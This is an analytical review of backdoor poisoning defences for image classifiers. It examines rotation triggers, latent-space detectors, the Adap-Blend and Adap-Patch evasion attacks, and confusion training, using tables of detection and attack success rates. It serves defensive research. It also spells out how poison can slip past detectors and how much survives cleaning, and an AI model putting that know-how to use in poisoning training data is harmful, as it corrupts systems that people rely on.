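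The detection rates of 40% to 80% are averages, and individual runs differ even more. Wu and colleagues trained the same network on the same poisoned data, changing only the random seed, which affects, for example, the network's starting parameters. In one GTSRB example, Activation Clustering caught more than 98% of the poison samples in four runs and none in the fifth. Plots of the latent representations show why. The rotated samples tend to cluster together, but in some runs they lie so close to the clean ones that an algorithm without labels can't separate them correctly.

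The paper's text says this example used the 90-degree trigger, but the results in its table fit 45 degrees better. Four runs above 98% and one at zero would average between 78.4% and 80%, and the table gives 79.82% for 45 degrees and 59.49% for 90. The average ASR after filtering, about 15%, also fits a single failed run, since one backdoor with an ASR of 62% to 65% would add 12 or 13 points to a five-run average. Two failed runs, which would be consistent with 59.49%, would add about 26. The angle in the text is therefore probably wrong, unless the table's two rows are swapped. In either case, the detector's success depends on the seed.

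A defender could train several models with different seeds, run the detector on each, and remove every sample it flags in any run. Spectral Signatures succeeded in two runs out of five on the faces rotated by 90 degrees. At that rate, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is about 92%. But each run also flags about 15% of the clean photographs. If the runs flagged them independently, the defender would lose about 56% of the clean data. The real loss would probably be smaller, since some photographs are likely to be outliers in every model.

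### Sharper tools for the same assumption

Two detectors from 2021 handle the natural variation of clean images better. SCAn, by Tang and colleagues, uses clean images to estimate how members of a class normally differ. It then tests whether the representations of each class in the suspect data fit two groups significantly better than one. SPECTRE, by Hayase and colleagues, estimates the variation of clean samples with robust statistics, which a small number of poison samples cannot distort much. It rescales the latent space so that clean samples vary about equally in every direction, then looks for outliers. Rescaling can reveal a small group of poison samples that variation in lighting or pose would otherwise hide.

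Qi and colleagues report that, against six earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, SPECTRE caught at least 96.4% of the poison samples and discarded only 0.2% of the clean images. One of the six was TaCT, which Tang and colleagues had presented as an attack that reduces latent separation. Its trigger works only on images from a chosen source class, much like a single-class rotation attack. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering missed many of TaCT's poison samples, but SCAn and SPECTRE caught them all. Wu and colleagues tested neither SCAn nor SPECTRE, so a better analysis of the latent space might still find rotated samples more reliably.

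Better analysis helps only if poisoned and clean samples are separated to some degree. Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker could deliberately suppress this separation without controlling the training, and designed two attacks to do so, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. The silhouette score, which measures how distinct two groups are, was at least 0.26 for the six earlier attacks but fell to 0.11 for Adap-Blend and 0.09 for Adap-Patch. The table shows each detector's detection rate, followed by the ASR of a model trained on the filtered data, both in per cent.

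| Detector | TaCT | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ASR only) | 96.5 | 76.5 | 97.5 |
| Spectral Signatures | 62.9 / 96.4 | 13.3 / 62.0 | 10.0 / 93.1 |
| Activation Clustering | 33.1 / 65.2 | 0.0 / 76.0 | 0.0 / 97.5 |
| SCAn | 100.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 78.2 | 0.0 / 97.5 |
| SPECTRE | 100.0 / 1.7 | 6.9 / 69.0 | 0.0 / 94.8 |

None of the four detectors stopped either attack. Spectral Signatures removed 62.9% of TaCT's poison samples (first column), but the retrained model's ASR hardly changed.

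The attacks have limits. Adap-Blend succeeds less often than the simpler blending attack it builds on, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89.0%. Both attacks become much easier to detect when the number of poison samples grows to about 1,000 among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, because the network then learns a strong signal for the trigger anyway. Qi and colleagues also still found a difference between poisoned and clean samples when they used the poison labels to draw the best boundary between them, though a detector has to find that boundary without the labels.

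In some of Wu and colleagues' runs, rotation weakened the latent separation between poisoned and clean samples even though the attacker did nothing to evade detection beyond keeping the poison rate low. An attacker who knew about these detectors could probably do better. In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) still treat latent separability as a fundamental difference between backdoored and clean models, but criticise the usual ways of measuring it, by clustering and by distance. In their later work on proactive detection, Qi and colleagues instead change the training so that the defender doesn't have to rely on a separation that ordinary training may not produce.

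## How does confusion training make poison samples reveal themselves?

In confusion training, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and, at the same time, on a small set of trusted images with wrong labels that change at every step. The wrong labels destroy the network's ability to recognise clean images, but the link between the trigger and the target class survives because nothing in the trusted images contradicts it. If the network still predicts a training sample's label, the sample is probably poisoned. The evidence for the method is mainly experimental. A proof also exists, but it covers only a linear model with two classes, and its derivation has gaps.

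### Using control over the training

The detectors that Wu and colleagues tried on rotated images all examine a model after ordinary training. Qi and colleagues call this post-hoc detection. It works if ordinary training happens to make the model treat poison and clean samples differently. The defender does nothing to cause that difference.

A defender who has the training data also controls the training, so they can train a separate model just to find poison. That model won't be the one in use, so it doesn't have to be a good classifier. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend proactive detection, in which the defender changes the data or the training procedure so that the model has to treat poisoned and clean samples differently.

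They write both approaches as optimisation problems. In simplified notation, let $\tilde{D}$ be the suspect dataset, $D_{\text{res}}$ the reserved clean set and $\mathcal{A}$ the ordinary training algorithm, so that $\mathcal{A}(\tilde{D})$ is the model it produces. A detection rule $g$ uses a model to decide which samples to flag, and $Q$ measures how good the decisions are, for example by the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. The post-hoc defender chooses only the rule:

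$$\max_{g}\; Q\big(g,\ \mathcal{A}(\tilde{D})\big)$$

The proactive defender also chooses the procedure $\mathcal{P}$ that produces the model:

$$\max_{\mathcal{P},\,g}\; Q\big(g,\ \mathcal{P}(\tilde{D}, D_{\text{res}})\big)$$

Qi and colleagues conclude that proactive detection is never worse than detection after ordinary training. The proactive defender can choose ordinary training as $\mathcal{P}$, so the best result over all procedures is at least as good as the best result for that one.

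This is correct, but it compares ideal choices that no defender can make, because calculating $Q$ requires knowing which samples are poison, and that is what the defender is trying to find out. A defender has to choose $\mathcal{P}$ on other grounds, and a bad choice can do much worse than ordinary training. For example, a procedure that stops before the network has learned the trigger leaves nothing to detect. The argument is a good reason to look for proactive methods, but it doesn't show that confusion training or any other particular method works.

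*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) groups confusion training with other defences that exploit a "home-field advantage", and notes that they assume a stronger defender. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't use them.

### The algorithm

In its basic form, confusion training has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset in the usual way, so that it fits both the clean and the poison samples.
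2. Draw a random batch of suspect images and keep the labels they came with.
3. Draw a random batch of images from the reserved clean set and give each one a random wrong label.
4. Calculate the network's loss on both batches and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times.
6. Run every suspect image through the network and flag those whose label matches the network's answer.

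The loss in step 4 is a weighted average:

$$\ell_{\text{ct}} = \frac{\ell\big(f(\tilde{X};\theta),\,\tilde{Y}\big) + (\lambda-1)\,\ell\big(f(X';\theta),\,Y^{*}\big)}{\lambda}$$

Here $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Y}$ are the suspect images and their labels, $X'$ are the trusted images, $Y^{*}$ are their random wrong labels, and $f$ is the network with parameters $\theta$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the wrong labels get. Qi and colleagues use $\lambda = 20$, which gives the suspect batch 5% of the weight and the mislabelled batch 95%. They repeat the cycle 6,000 times with 2,000 trusted images.

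The last step treats a sample as suspicious if the network's prediction matches the sample's label. A match normally suggests that the label is right, but after confusion training, the network should mispredict almost every correctly labeled sample.

### One clean and one poisoned stop sign

Suppose there are ten types of sign, the trigger is a 45-degree tilt and the target class is "speed limit 20". The suspect data contains an upright stop sign labeled "stop" and a tilted one labeled "speed limit 20".

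A network gives each class a score and turns the scores into probabilities, which are proportional to $e$ raised to the power of the score. Suppose that after ordinary training, the features of a stop sign add 7 to the score for "stop", a steep tilt adds 12 to the score for "speed limit 20", and all other scores are zero. These numbers are invented, but a backdoored network should behave similarly. The network gives the upright sign's label, "stop", a probability of 99.2%, and the tilted sign's label, "speed limit 20", a probability of 99.3%. Because it fits both images about equally well, a defender who looked only at its answers would have no reason to suspect either.

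Confusion training then gives a trusted stop sign the wrong label "no entry". The network assigns that label a probability of about 0.09%, so the loss on the image is about 7.0, compared with about 0.008 for the correctly labelled stop sign in the suspect data. After weighting, the wrong label contributes about 6.7 to the total loss and the correct one 0.0004, so training pushes the network almost entirely towards giving up the answer "stop". The next step might label another trusted stop sign "yield", and so on through all nine wrong classes.

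The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the weighted shares of the training labels. If stop signs are equally common in both batches, 5% of the weight on upright stop signs goes to "stop" and the other 95% is spread over nine wrong classes, 10.6% each. To match these shares, the network has to lower the stop sign's score for "stop" from 7 to about −0.75.

| Image | Label in the suspect data | Probability of that label after ordinary training | After confusion training |
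|---|---|---|---|
| Upright stop sign | stop | 99.2% | 5.0% |
| Stop sign tilted by 45° | speed limit 20 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

The network now misclassifies the upright stop sign, so the defender keeps that image. It still classifies the tilted sign as "speed limit 20", so the defender removes that one. The tilted sign has become slightly easier to fit because the effect of the tilt no longer competes with a high score for "stop". An upright "speed limit 20" sign has the same label as the poison sample but not the tilt, so the network should misclassify it too, and the defender should keep it.

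The example assumes that the sign's features and its tilt contribute separately to the scores, and that confusion training doesn't change the tilt's contribution. Either assumption may fail in a real network.

### Does the trigger's link really survive?

The usual argument is that the link between the trigger and the target label survives because the trusted images don't contain the trigger, so their wrong labels can't contradict it. But a network uses the same parameters for clean and triggered images, so thousands of training steps that disrupt its answers on clean images could also disrupt the backdoor.

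In *BaDExpert*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) isolated this effect by further training backdoored networks on mislabelled clean images alone. With a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.0001, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 50%, while the ASR hardly changed. This happened with all 12 attacks they tried, including Nguyen and Tran's warp, and they saw the same pattern with a blended trigger on GTSRB and ImageNet. The pattern did not depend on how they chose the wrong labels.

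With a learning rate ten times as high, however, the networks lost both clean accuracy and the backdoor. Xie and colleagues think this explains why SEAM, an earlier defence that also trains on mislabelled clean images, removed the backdoor along with the normal behaviour. This training evidently does make a network forget the backdoor, but more slowly than the normal task.

Confusion training uses a learning rate of 0.001, about the rate at which Xie and colleagues lost the backdoor. The comparison is loose because other settings may differ, but it suggests that the suspect batches are needed to preserve the backdoor. These batches repeatedly train the network on the poison samples with the attacker's label. If the wrong labels begin to weaken the link between the trigger and that label, the loss on the poison samples rises and pushes the parameters back.

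It's less clear how far this carries over to rotation. A yellow square occupies its own pixels, whereas a tilted stop sign has the same colours and shape as an upright one, so the network may use largely the same features for both. The nearest evidence in *BaDExpert* concerns natural backdoors, which are patterns that act like triggers on networks trained only on clean data and so must depend on features the network uses for its normal task. On CIFAR-10, training on mislabelled images reduced clean accuracy from 94.2% to 44.8% but the natural trigger's success rate only from 99.2% to 95.3%. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 41.0% and the success rate from 99.3% to 83.0%. The triggers still usually worked on both datasets, though less reliably on traffic signs.

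A defender who suspects rotation also has to be careful with data augmentation. If the defender rotated the trusted images at random, tilted signs with random labels would enter the mislabelled batch, which carries 95% of the weight. These signs would contradict the attacker's rule, and the poison samples could stop standing out. For the same reason, the reserved clean set shouldn't contain many signs that are naturally tilted by the trigger angle. An early version of the work, *Fight Poison with Poison*, used no augmentation in confusion training.

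### Keeping the wrong labels effective

If the 2,000 wrong labels stayed fixed, a deep network could memorise them, reducing the loss on the trusted images to almost nothing while still recognising every other stop sign correctly. Its predictions would then match the labels of most clean samples, and the defender would flag nearly the whole dataset. Qi and colleagues therefore draw new wrong labels at every step. With ten classes, no network can get the average loss on such labels below about 2.2, the natural logarithm of nine, so training on them keeps disrupting its ability to recognise images correctly.

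The random labels must also exclude the true class. Otherwise, in the worked example, the random labels would give each of the ten classes 9.5% of the weight, and the suspect data would give the true class, "stop", another 5%. With 14.5%, "stop" would remain the network's top prediction. An ideally trained network's predictions would then match every clean label, however large $\lambda$ was. Excluding the true class gives "stop" 5.0% and each other class 10.6%.

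By the same calculation, excluding the true class is enough only if $\lambda$ is larger than the number of classes. With the 43 classes of GTSRB and $\lambda = 20$, the true class would get 5.0% and each wrong class only 2.3%. Yet the method does work on traffic signs, so real training must differ from this idealized calculation. One plausible reason is that the network never settles into the average. In *Fight Poison with Poison*, all the trusted images in a batch have their labels shifted by the same number of places in the list of classes, and the shift changes at every step, so the network is always adapting to the most recent shifts. That version gives the wrong labels slightly less weight on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, so Qi and colleagues evidently didn't scale $\lambda$ with the number of classes.

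To exclude the true class, the defender needs to know it, but labelling even a small set costs money. Qi and colleagues instead use an ordinary network trained on the suspect data to label the trusted images. Its backdoor does no harm here because the trusted images don't contain the trigger. In their experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was right about 94% of the time. For the other 6% of images, a random label that excludes the classifier's wrong guess has a one-in-nine chance of being the true class, so fewer than 1% of the trusted images would get a correct label by accident at any step.

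### Concentrating the poison

In the basic algorithm, the poison samples have very little influence. On CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 0.3%, they make up 0.3% of a typical suspect batch, and the suspect batch has 5% of the weight. The poison samples therefore get about 0.015% of the total weight, which may not be enough to preserve the attacker's rule. Another problem is that the network usually still fits several per cent of the clean samples.

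Qi and colleagues address both problems by running confusion training in six rounds, which they compare to distillation. After each round, they rank the suspect images by loss and keep only those with the lowest losses for the next round. The network fits the poison samples best, so these should remain while most clean samples drop out. The table shows what this process would achieve on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 if all 150 poison samples remained after every round.

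| Round | Suspect images in training | Share that are poison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 25,000 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 15% |
| 6 | 500 | 30% |

By the last round, the poison samples' share of the images is a hundred times what it was at the start. For a very small attack, that share is still low. The four rotated stop signs in Wu and colleagues' smallest attack on GTSRB would make up only about 1% of the 392 images left in round six.

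A poison sample that is cut for its high loss in one round can return in the next, because each ranking covers the whole suspect dataset. The final check also covers every image. This matters when there are many poison samples. At a poison rate of 5%, CIFAR-10 contains 2,500 of them, and the last training set has room for at most a fifth of those.

Each round begins with ordinary training on the remaining images. The six training sets together are 1.77 times the size of the original, and Qi and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training. On a single 2018-model graphics card, confusion training took 150 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 93 minutes on GTSRB, while Spectral Signatures took 77 and 41 minutes. After either method, the developer still has to train the final classifier.

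### Finding the target class

The network still fits some clean samples after six rounds. If the final network still predicted the given labels for 3% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the defender would discard about 1,500 clean images, most of them from classes that the attacker never used. Knowing the target class would reduce that number to about 150.

Qi and colleagues look for the target class in the latent representations of the final network. For each class, they reduce these vectors to two dimensions and call the resulting set of points $S$. They divide it into $S_0$, the samples whose label the network contradicts, and $S_1$, those whose label it still predicts. They then ask whether two bell curves, one for each group, describe the class much better than a single curve:

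$$L = \left(\frac{\prod_{s\in S_0} N(s;\hat\mu_0,\hat\sigma_0)\,\prod_{s\in S_1} N(s;\hat\mu_1,\hat\sigma_1)}{\prod_{s\in S} N(s;\hat\mu,\hat\sigma)}\right)^{1/|S|}$$

Here $N$ is the density at $s$ of a two-dimensional Gaussian with the group's mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\sigma$. The root turns the ratio into an average per sample. If $L$ exceeds 2, meaning that the pair of Gaussians makes a typical sample more than twice as likely, the class counts as a possible target. From these classes, the defender removes only the samples whose label the network still predicts. More than one class can qualify, and ideally none does if the data is clean.

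In the clean classes, the few samples that the network still fits should look much like the rest, so a second curve adds little. In the target class, most of $S_1$ should be poison and lie some distance from the other samples. *Fight Poison with Poison* fitted the curves with a standard algorithm for Gaussian mixtures, which had to group the samples itself. The later version takes the groups directly from the network's predictions.

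This brings latent separation back in, although here the defender has trained the network to produce it. The test also becomes harder to pass as the number of poison samples falls. If the two groups are equally spread out, a short calculation gives

$$L = \sqrt{1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of the class in $S_1$, $d$ is the distance between the group averages and $\sigma$ is the spread along the line between them. With 150 poison samples among 5,000 clean ones, $L$ exceeds 2 once the distance is about 10 times the spread. With four rotated stop signs in a GTSRB class of average size, the distance would have to be about 26 times the spread. Spectral Signatures' guarantee required about 37 times in the same situation, so confusion training doesn't escape the difficulty of very small attacks through this test. It has to create a much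 wider gap than ordinary training does. If it fails to, the defender skips the target class and removes nothing, even when the network has singled out every poison sample correctly.

### What the theory proves

Qi and colleagues also analyse confusion training mathematically, using a simple model with two classes. Each image is a list of $d$ numbers, with random noise in every position. Images of the non-target class have a raised value $\mu$ in one group of $k$ positions, and images of the target class have it in another group. The trigger raises a third group of $k$ positions, where clean images have only noise. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers, with adjustable weights, and the sign of the sum determines the class.

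The informal theorem says that if the learning rate is small enough, there is a number of training steps after which confusion training very probably has a detection rate of at least $1-\varepsilon$ and a false positive rate of at most $\varepsilon$, for an exponentially small $\varepsilon$. (This $\varepsilon$ is an error rate, not the share of poison samples.)

The argument uses the fact that training changes a linear model's weights by adding up the training images, each with a sign that depends on its label and an amount $\beta$ that depends on how badly the model fitted it. For a clean image of the non-target class, the change in favour of the correct answer is, apart from noise,

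$$k\mu^2\left(\sum_{\text{clean}}\beta \;-\; \sum_{\text{mislabelled}}\beta \;-\; \sum_{\text{poison}}\beta\right)$$

The first sum covers the suspect data's clean images of that class, and the second covers the trusted images of the same class with their labels flipped. Qi and colleagues expect the two to cancel because both sets of images come from the same distribution. In this model, that leaves the poison samples, which have the content of the non-target class but the label of the target class, and so help push the classifier towards the wrong answer for clean images of the non-target class. For a poison sample the signs are reversed, and the trigger's positions push the classifier further towards the attacker's label.

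The theorem's assumptions are far from the conditions of a deep network trained on photographs. It requires $d$, the number of values in each image, to be at least on the order of $n^2 \log n$, where $n$ is the number of clean images. For 50,000 images, that is about 27 billion values per image even if the unspecified constant is only 1, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The theorem also assumes two classes, which leaves only one wrong label per image, so the analysis can't show what changing the labels achieves. It places the trigger in otherwise unused positions, which makes it more like a sticker than a rotation. Qi and colleagues say that the analysis provides no security guarantee for deep networks in general.

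The derivation is incomplete even for the linear model. Before confusion training starts, ordinary training gives the classifier a margin in favour of the correct answer on clean images. This margin counteracts forgetting, but the derivation includes it only in the early formulas and omits it from the final inequalities.

The derivation also covers only clean images of the non-target class. For clean images of the target class, the correct and flipped labels would cancel in the same way, but the poison samples wouldn't push these images towards the wrong answer because their content is different. Only the margin from ordinary training would remain, and it favours the correct label, so the model could keep fitting these images. The real algorithm gives the wrong labels 19 times the weight of the suspect data, which should supply the missing push, but the proof doesn't include this weighting.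 These images matter most for false positives because, once the defender has found the target class, they are the only clean images the detector can still wrongly remove.

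## How well does confusion training find poison samples, rotated ones included?

In its main tests, confusion training found between 94% and 100% of the poison samples and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. It found 83.6% of the rotated poison samples, and a network retrained on the cleaned data still classified 7.2% of rotated test images as the target class. The rotation result comes from one test, probably on CIFAR-10, by a team that included some of the attack's inventors. In another group's tests on other triggers, confusion training found nearly all the poison samples in most cases and none in some.

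### The main comparison

Qi and colleagues tested confusion training against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB. They trained a ResNet-18 with 2,000 trusted images and repeated each experiment three times. For each attack, they tried to pick the lowest poison rate that still gave a high ASR. On CIFAR-10 this was usually 0.3% (150 images), but WaNet's warp needed 5%. The trusted images came from the test set of the same benchmark, so they probably match the training data more closely than a defender's own photographs would.

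The table compares confusion training with SCAn and SPECTRE, two of the strongest competing methods. Each cell shows the detection rate followed by the false positive rate, both in per cent.

| Attack | SCAn, CIFAR-10 | SPECTRE, CIFAR-10 | Confusion training, CIFAR-10 | SCAn, GTSRB | SPECTRE, GTSRB | Confusion training, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100 / 1.5 | 100 / 2.0 | 100 / 1.0 | 99.0 / 0.9 | 98.4 / 7.1 | 100 / 0.0 |
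| Blended pattern | 93.1 / 0.0 | 100 / 2.0 | 100 / 1.6 | 95.5 / 2.3 | 98.7 / 8.1 | 100 / 0.4 |
| WaNet (warp) | 87.7 / 0.0 | 88.7 / 22.7 | 96.5 / 0.3 | 93.1 / 1.6 | 0.0 / 10.2 | 99.6 / 0.6 |
| TaCT | 0.0 / 1.6 | 100 / 2.0 | 100 / 1.5 | 100 / 2.6 | 0.0 / 5.5 | 98.5 / 2.4 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.0 / 2.0 | 77.8 / 2.0 | 96.0 / 2.8 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 3.7 | 94.2 / 2.6 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.0 / 1.6 | 90.2 / 2.0 | 96.2 / 3.5 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 3.5 | 98.3 / 1.6 |

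Confusion training has no clear advantage against a simple patch. Its advantage is largest against the last three attacks, which suppress latent separation. SPECTRE detects these attacks fairly well on CIFAR-10 but finds none of their poison samples on GTSRB. It searches only the half of the classes that look most suspicious, so the zero detection rate suggests that it left out the target class. Qi and colleagues also gave SPECTRE an advantage by basing the number of images it removed on the true number of poison samples, which a real defender wouldn't know.

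SPECTRE did much better against Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10 than in the earlier study that introduced those attacks, where it found almost none of the poison samples. The choice of network may explain the difference. Qi and colleagues show that a standard ResNet-18, with 11.2 million parameters, separates Adap-Blend's poison samples much more clearly than a small ResNet-20 with 270,000. Good detection may therefore be partly due to the network rather than the detector.

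After the defender removed the flagged images and trained a new ResNet-18 on the rest, the ASR was at most 3.7% in all 20 combinations of attack and dataset. Clean accuracy was at least 92.4% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on GTSRB.

Confusion training can also reduce accuracy when the training data contains no poison. On clean CIFAR-10, it discarded 2.2% of the images, and accuracy after retraining fell from 94.1% to 92.2%. SentiNet, a detector that looks for small image regions with too much influence on the classifier's prediction, discarded 5.0%, but accuracy fell only to 93.4%, so the number of discarded images can't fully explain the drop. Confusion training removes images only from the classes it suspects, so the losses probably fall on a few classes. A developer should check the accuracy of each class after cleaning.

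### The rotation test

Confusion training relies on the network still fitting the poison samples after it has stopped recognising clean images. Most triggers make this easy because they add a pattern that clean images don't contain. Qi and colleagues therefore chose the rotation attack of Wu and colleagues, which adds no such pattern.

At a poison rate of 1%, confusion training found 83.6% of the rotated poison samples and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the clean ones. A ResNet-18 retrained on the remaining data had an attack success rate of 7.2% and a clean accuracy of 92.9%. Qi and colleagues count a detector as successful if it finds more than 80% of the poison samples, so confusion training only narrowly succeeded against rotation. Rotation was harder to detect than any attack in the main comparison.

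These four percentages are almost all that Qi and colleagues report about the test. They don't name the dataset or the trigger angle, and the appendix that lists the settings of the other attacks omits rotation. The clean accuracy suggests that the dataset was CIFAR-10, because the retrained networks always reached at least 96.0% on GTSRB. The poison rate suggests a multiple-class attack, since Wu and colleagues never used more than 0.05% for single-class attacks. Qi and colleagues say they followed the original configuration, but the original experiments used traffic signs, faces and bottles, not CIFAR-10.

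Wu and colleagues avoided black corners by cutting each rotated picture out of a larger photograph. That isn't possible with CIFAR-10, because its images are only 32 pixels wide and the dataset doesn't include their surroundings. If Qi and colleagues rotated them with ordinary image software, the poison samples probably had black corners, which are the kind of added pattern the test was supposed to avoid. Confusion training might then do worse against a tilted sign with a natural background than it did in that test.

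The 7.2% is also hard to interpret without the ASR before cleaning. A drop from 95% would mean that cleaning removed most of the backdoor, while a drop from 30% would mean that the attack was weak to begin with. Some of the remaining successes may also be ordinary mistakes. The CIFAR-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues misclassified about a quarter of images rotated by random angles of up to 30 degrees. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2.7% of images would fall in any particular one, and larger angles would probably cause more mistakes. The backdoor may therefore have been weaker after cleaning than 7.2% suggests.

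Qi and colleagues don't explain why they caught fewer rotated samples than other kinds of poison samples. One plausible reason is that CIFAR-10 contains aircraft and animals photographed at many angles. Some trusted images would then resemble rotated ones, and their random labels would make the attacker's rule harder for the model to learn. If this is right, the detector might do better on traffic signs, which are nearly always upright.

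### What the detector leaves behind

For an attacker, the number of poison samples that remain matters more than the share that the detector finds. If the training set has a poison rate of $\rho$, its poison rate after cleaning is

$$\rho' = \frac{\rho\,(1-\text{TPR})}{\rho\,(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-\rho)\,(1-\text{FPR})}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a poison rate of 1% means 500 poison samples. At the rates measured in the rotation test, the defender removes 418 of them and leaves 82, which is about 0.17% of the remaining data. The defender also discards 1,386 clean images, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged images are poison. If all of those clean images came from the target class, that class would lose about 28% of its clean examples.

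A poison rate of 0.17% is more than three times the highest rate Wu and colleagues used for single-class attacks on GTSRB, where 0.01% to 0.05% was enough. But their poison samples were all stop signs, whereas the 82 images in a multiple-class attack would be spread over several classes. CIFAR-10 may also need more poison than GTSRB because its clean images vary more in orientation.

When Spectral Signatures was tested on rotated traffic signs, it left about 30 of 118 poison samples from a multiple-class attack, and the ASR after retraining was still about 42%. Confusion training left 82 poison samples, but the ASR was 7.2%, so the ASR doesn't depend only on how many poison samples remain. The difference may come from the dataset, a weaker attack, or which samples remain. Confusion training misses poison samples that the network no longer fits, and these could be the ones that contribute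 least to the backdoor, such as images of objects that look much the same when rotated.

If confusion training caught 83.6% of rotated traffic signs, it would leave the following numbers of them in GTSRB. The last column assumes the detector catches or misses each sample independently.

| Rotation attack on GTSRB | Poison samples | Average number left | Chance of catching all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-class, 0.01% | 4 | 0.7 | 49% |
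| Single-class, 0.025% | 10 | 1.6 | 17% |
| Single-class, 0.05% | 20 | 3.3 | 3% |
| Multiple-class, 0.30% | 118 | 19 | almost 0% |
| Multiple-class, 1.00% | 396 | 65 | almost 0% |

If the training set contained 20 rotated stop signs, at least four would remain after cleaning in about 42% of cases. Four were enough for an attack success rate (ASR) of 62% to 69% at trigger angles of 30 degrees or more. In the largest attack in the table, confusion training left 65 signs, about twice as many as Spectral Signatures did. A developer of a traffic-sign classifier therefore can't count on an ASR as low as 7.2% after cleaning.

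Even these figures may be optimistic for the small attacks, because Qi and colleagues never tested confusion training on a single-class rotation attack. The closest case is TaCT, whose trigger also works on only one source class. Confusion training found all of TaCT's poison samples on CIFAR-10, so limiting a trigger to one class doesn't by itself prevent detection. But TaCT used 150 poison samples, compared with four or twenty in the small attacks. The lowest poison rate in any of the CIFAR-10 tests was 0.1%, or 50 images, and there confusion training detected a somewhat smaller share of the poison samples from four attacks, including Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend.

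Flagged images are also harder to check by eye when an attack poisons very few images. If 20 stop signs were poisoned and the error rates matched those in the rotation test, the detector would flag about 1,100 images, of which only 17 would be poisoned.

### A trigger that depends on the true class

In most attacks, the trigger leads to a single target class, whatever else is in the picture. In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own target, so a triggered image of class 1 should be classified as class 2, a triggered image of class 2 as class 3, and so on. To do this, the network has to recognise the true class, which is the ability confusion training is meant to destroy.

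Qi and colleagues found that confusion training detected 86.6% of poison samples on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 1%, with a false positive rate of 2.2%, even though one would expect it to fail. Retraining on the cleaned data gave an attack success rate of 5.7% and a clean accuracy of 93.3%. Qi and colleagues suggest that poison samples always lie outside the range of clean data, so the network can fit them even when it no longer fits clean images. Another possibility is that the network still tells the classes apart internally and has only stopped giving the right labels to clean images.

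The test is also demanding because the 500 poison samples are divided among ten target classes, about 50 in each, and the defender has to identify all ten. Missing one class would lower the detection rate by about ten percentage points.

### Fewer trusted images and other networks

The detector wrongly flags more clean images when the defender has fewer trusted ones. With 250 trusted images instead of 2,000, Qi and colleagues still found between 84.3% and 100% of the poison samples of the 11 main attacks on CIFAR-10. But the false positive rate rose to 21.4% against Adap-Blend, enough to discard more than 10,000 clean images. The rate was 12.5% when the data contained no poison. Each class holds only a tenth of CIFAR-10, so the detector must have wrongly treated at least two clean classes as poisoned in some of those runs.

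Qi and colleagues attribute this to a small trusted set representing the clean images less well, so the wrong labels don't disrupt the network's answers on all of them. The damage to the final classifier was moderate, with clean accuracy staying at 91.7% or higher and the ASR at 5.2% or lower. This may be acceptable to someone with plenty of data, but probably not to someone with a few hundred pictures per class. They give no rotation results for the smaller trusted sets.

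The choice of network matters more. Results were stable across attacks with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. With VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, results varied widely and detection often failed, even though Qi and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each network. They attribute this to the two networks being hard to train, VGG-16 because it lacks the shortcut connections that let a signal skip layers, and DenseNet-121 because it is very deep.

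A defender can avoid this problem by searching for poison with ResNet-18, whatever network the final product uses. But they may not notice if the detector fails, because they can't measure the detection rate without knowing which samples are poison. They could add their own poison samples and see whether the detector flags them, although this would only test the trigger they chose.

### ImageNet and the meaning of a low false positive rate

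Qi and colleagues also tried the method on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, using 5,000 trusted images. They tested two patch triggers and a blended pattern, each at a poison rate of 1%. The detection rate was between 99.5% and 100%, and the false positive rate was 0.1%. After retraining, the ASR was at most 0.1% and clean accuracy did not fall.

They then trained a vision transformer on the cleaned data. It reached about 80.7% accuracy, compared with about 67.5% for ResNet-18, and its ASR was zero. Each transformer result comes from a single run, but the results support cleaning data with a small network and then training a large one. Confusion training also works outside image classification. In a malware dataset of 600,000 descriptions of Windows programs, it found at least 99.8% of the poison samples, with a false positive rate of 3%.

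The ImageNet test is easier than its size suggests. A poison rate of 1% is about 13,000 images, all labeled as the target class, while an average class has about 1,300. The target class would be about ten times as large as the others, so a defender could find it by counting labels.

The false positive rate of 0.1% on ImageNet is also less impressive than it looks. If the detector suspects only the target class, it can wrongly remove only the clean images of that class, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10 but a thousandth of ImageNet. A rate of 0.1% on ImageNet is about 1,300 images, so the detector could have removed every clean image in the target class. Average accuracy would barely fall, because one class in a thousand contributes at most 0.1 percentage points. Qi and colleagues suspect that the rate is low because clean images in a large, complicated dataset are harder for the network to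 memorise, but the size of the target class would be a simpler explanation, at least for the poisoned data.

### Tests by other groups

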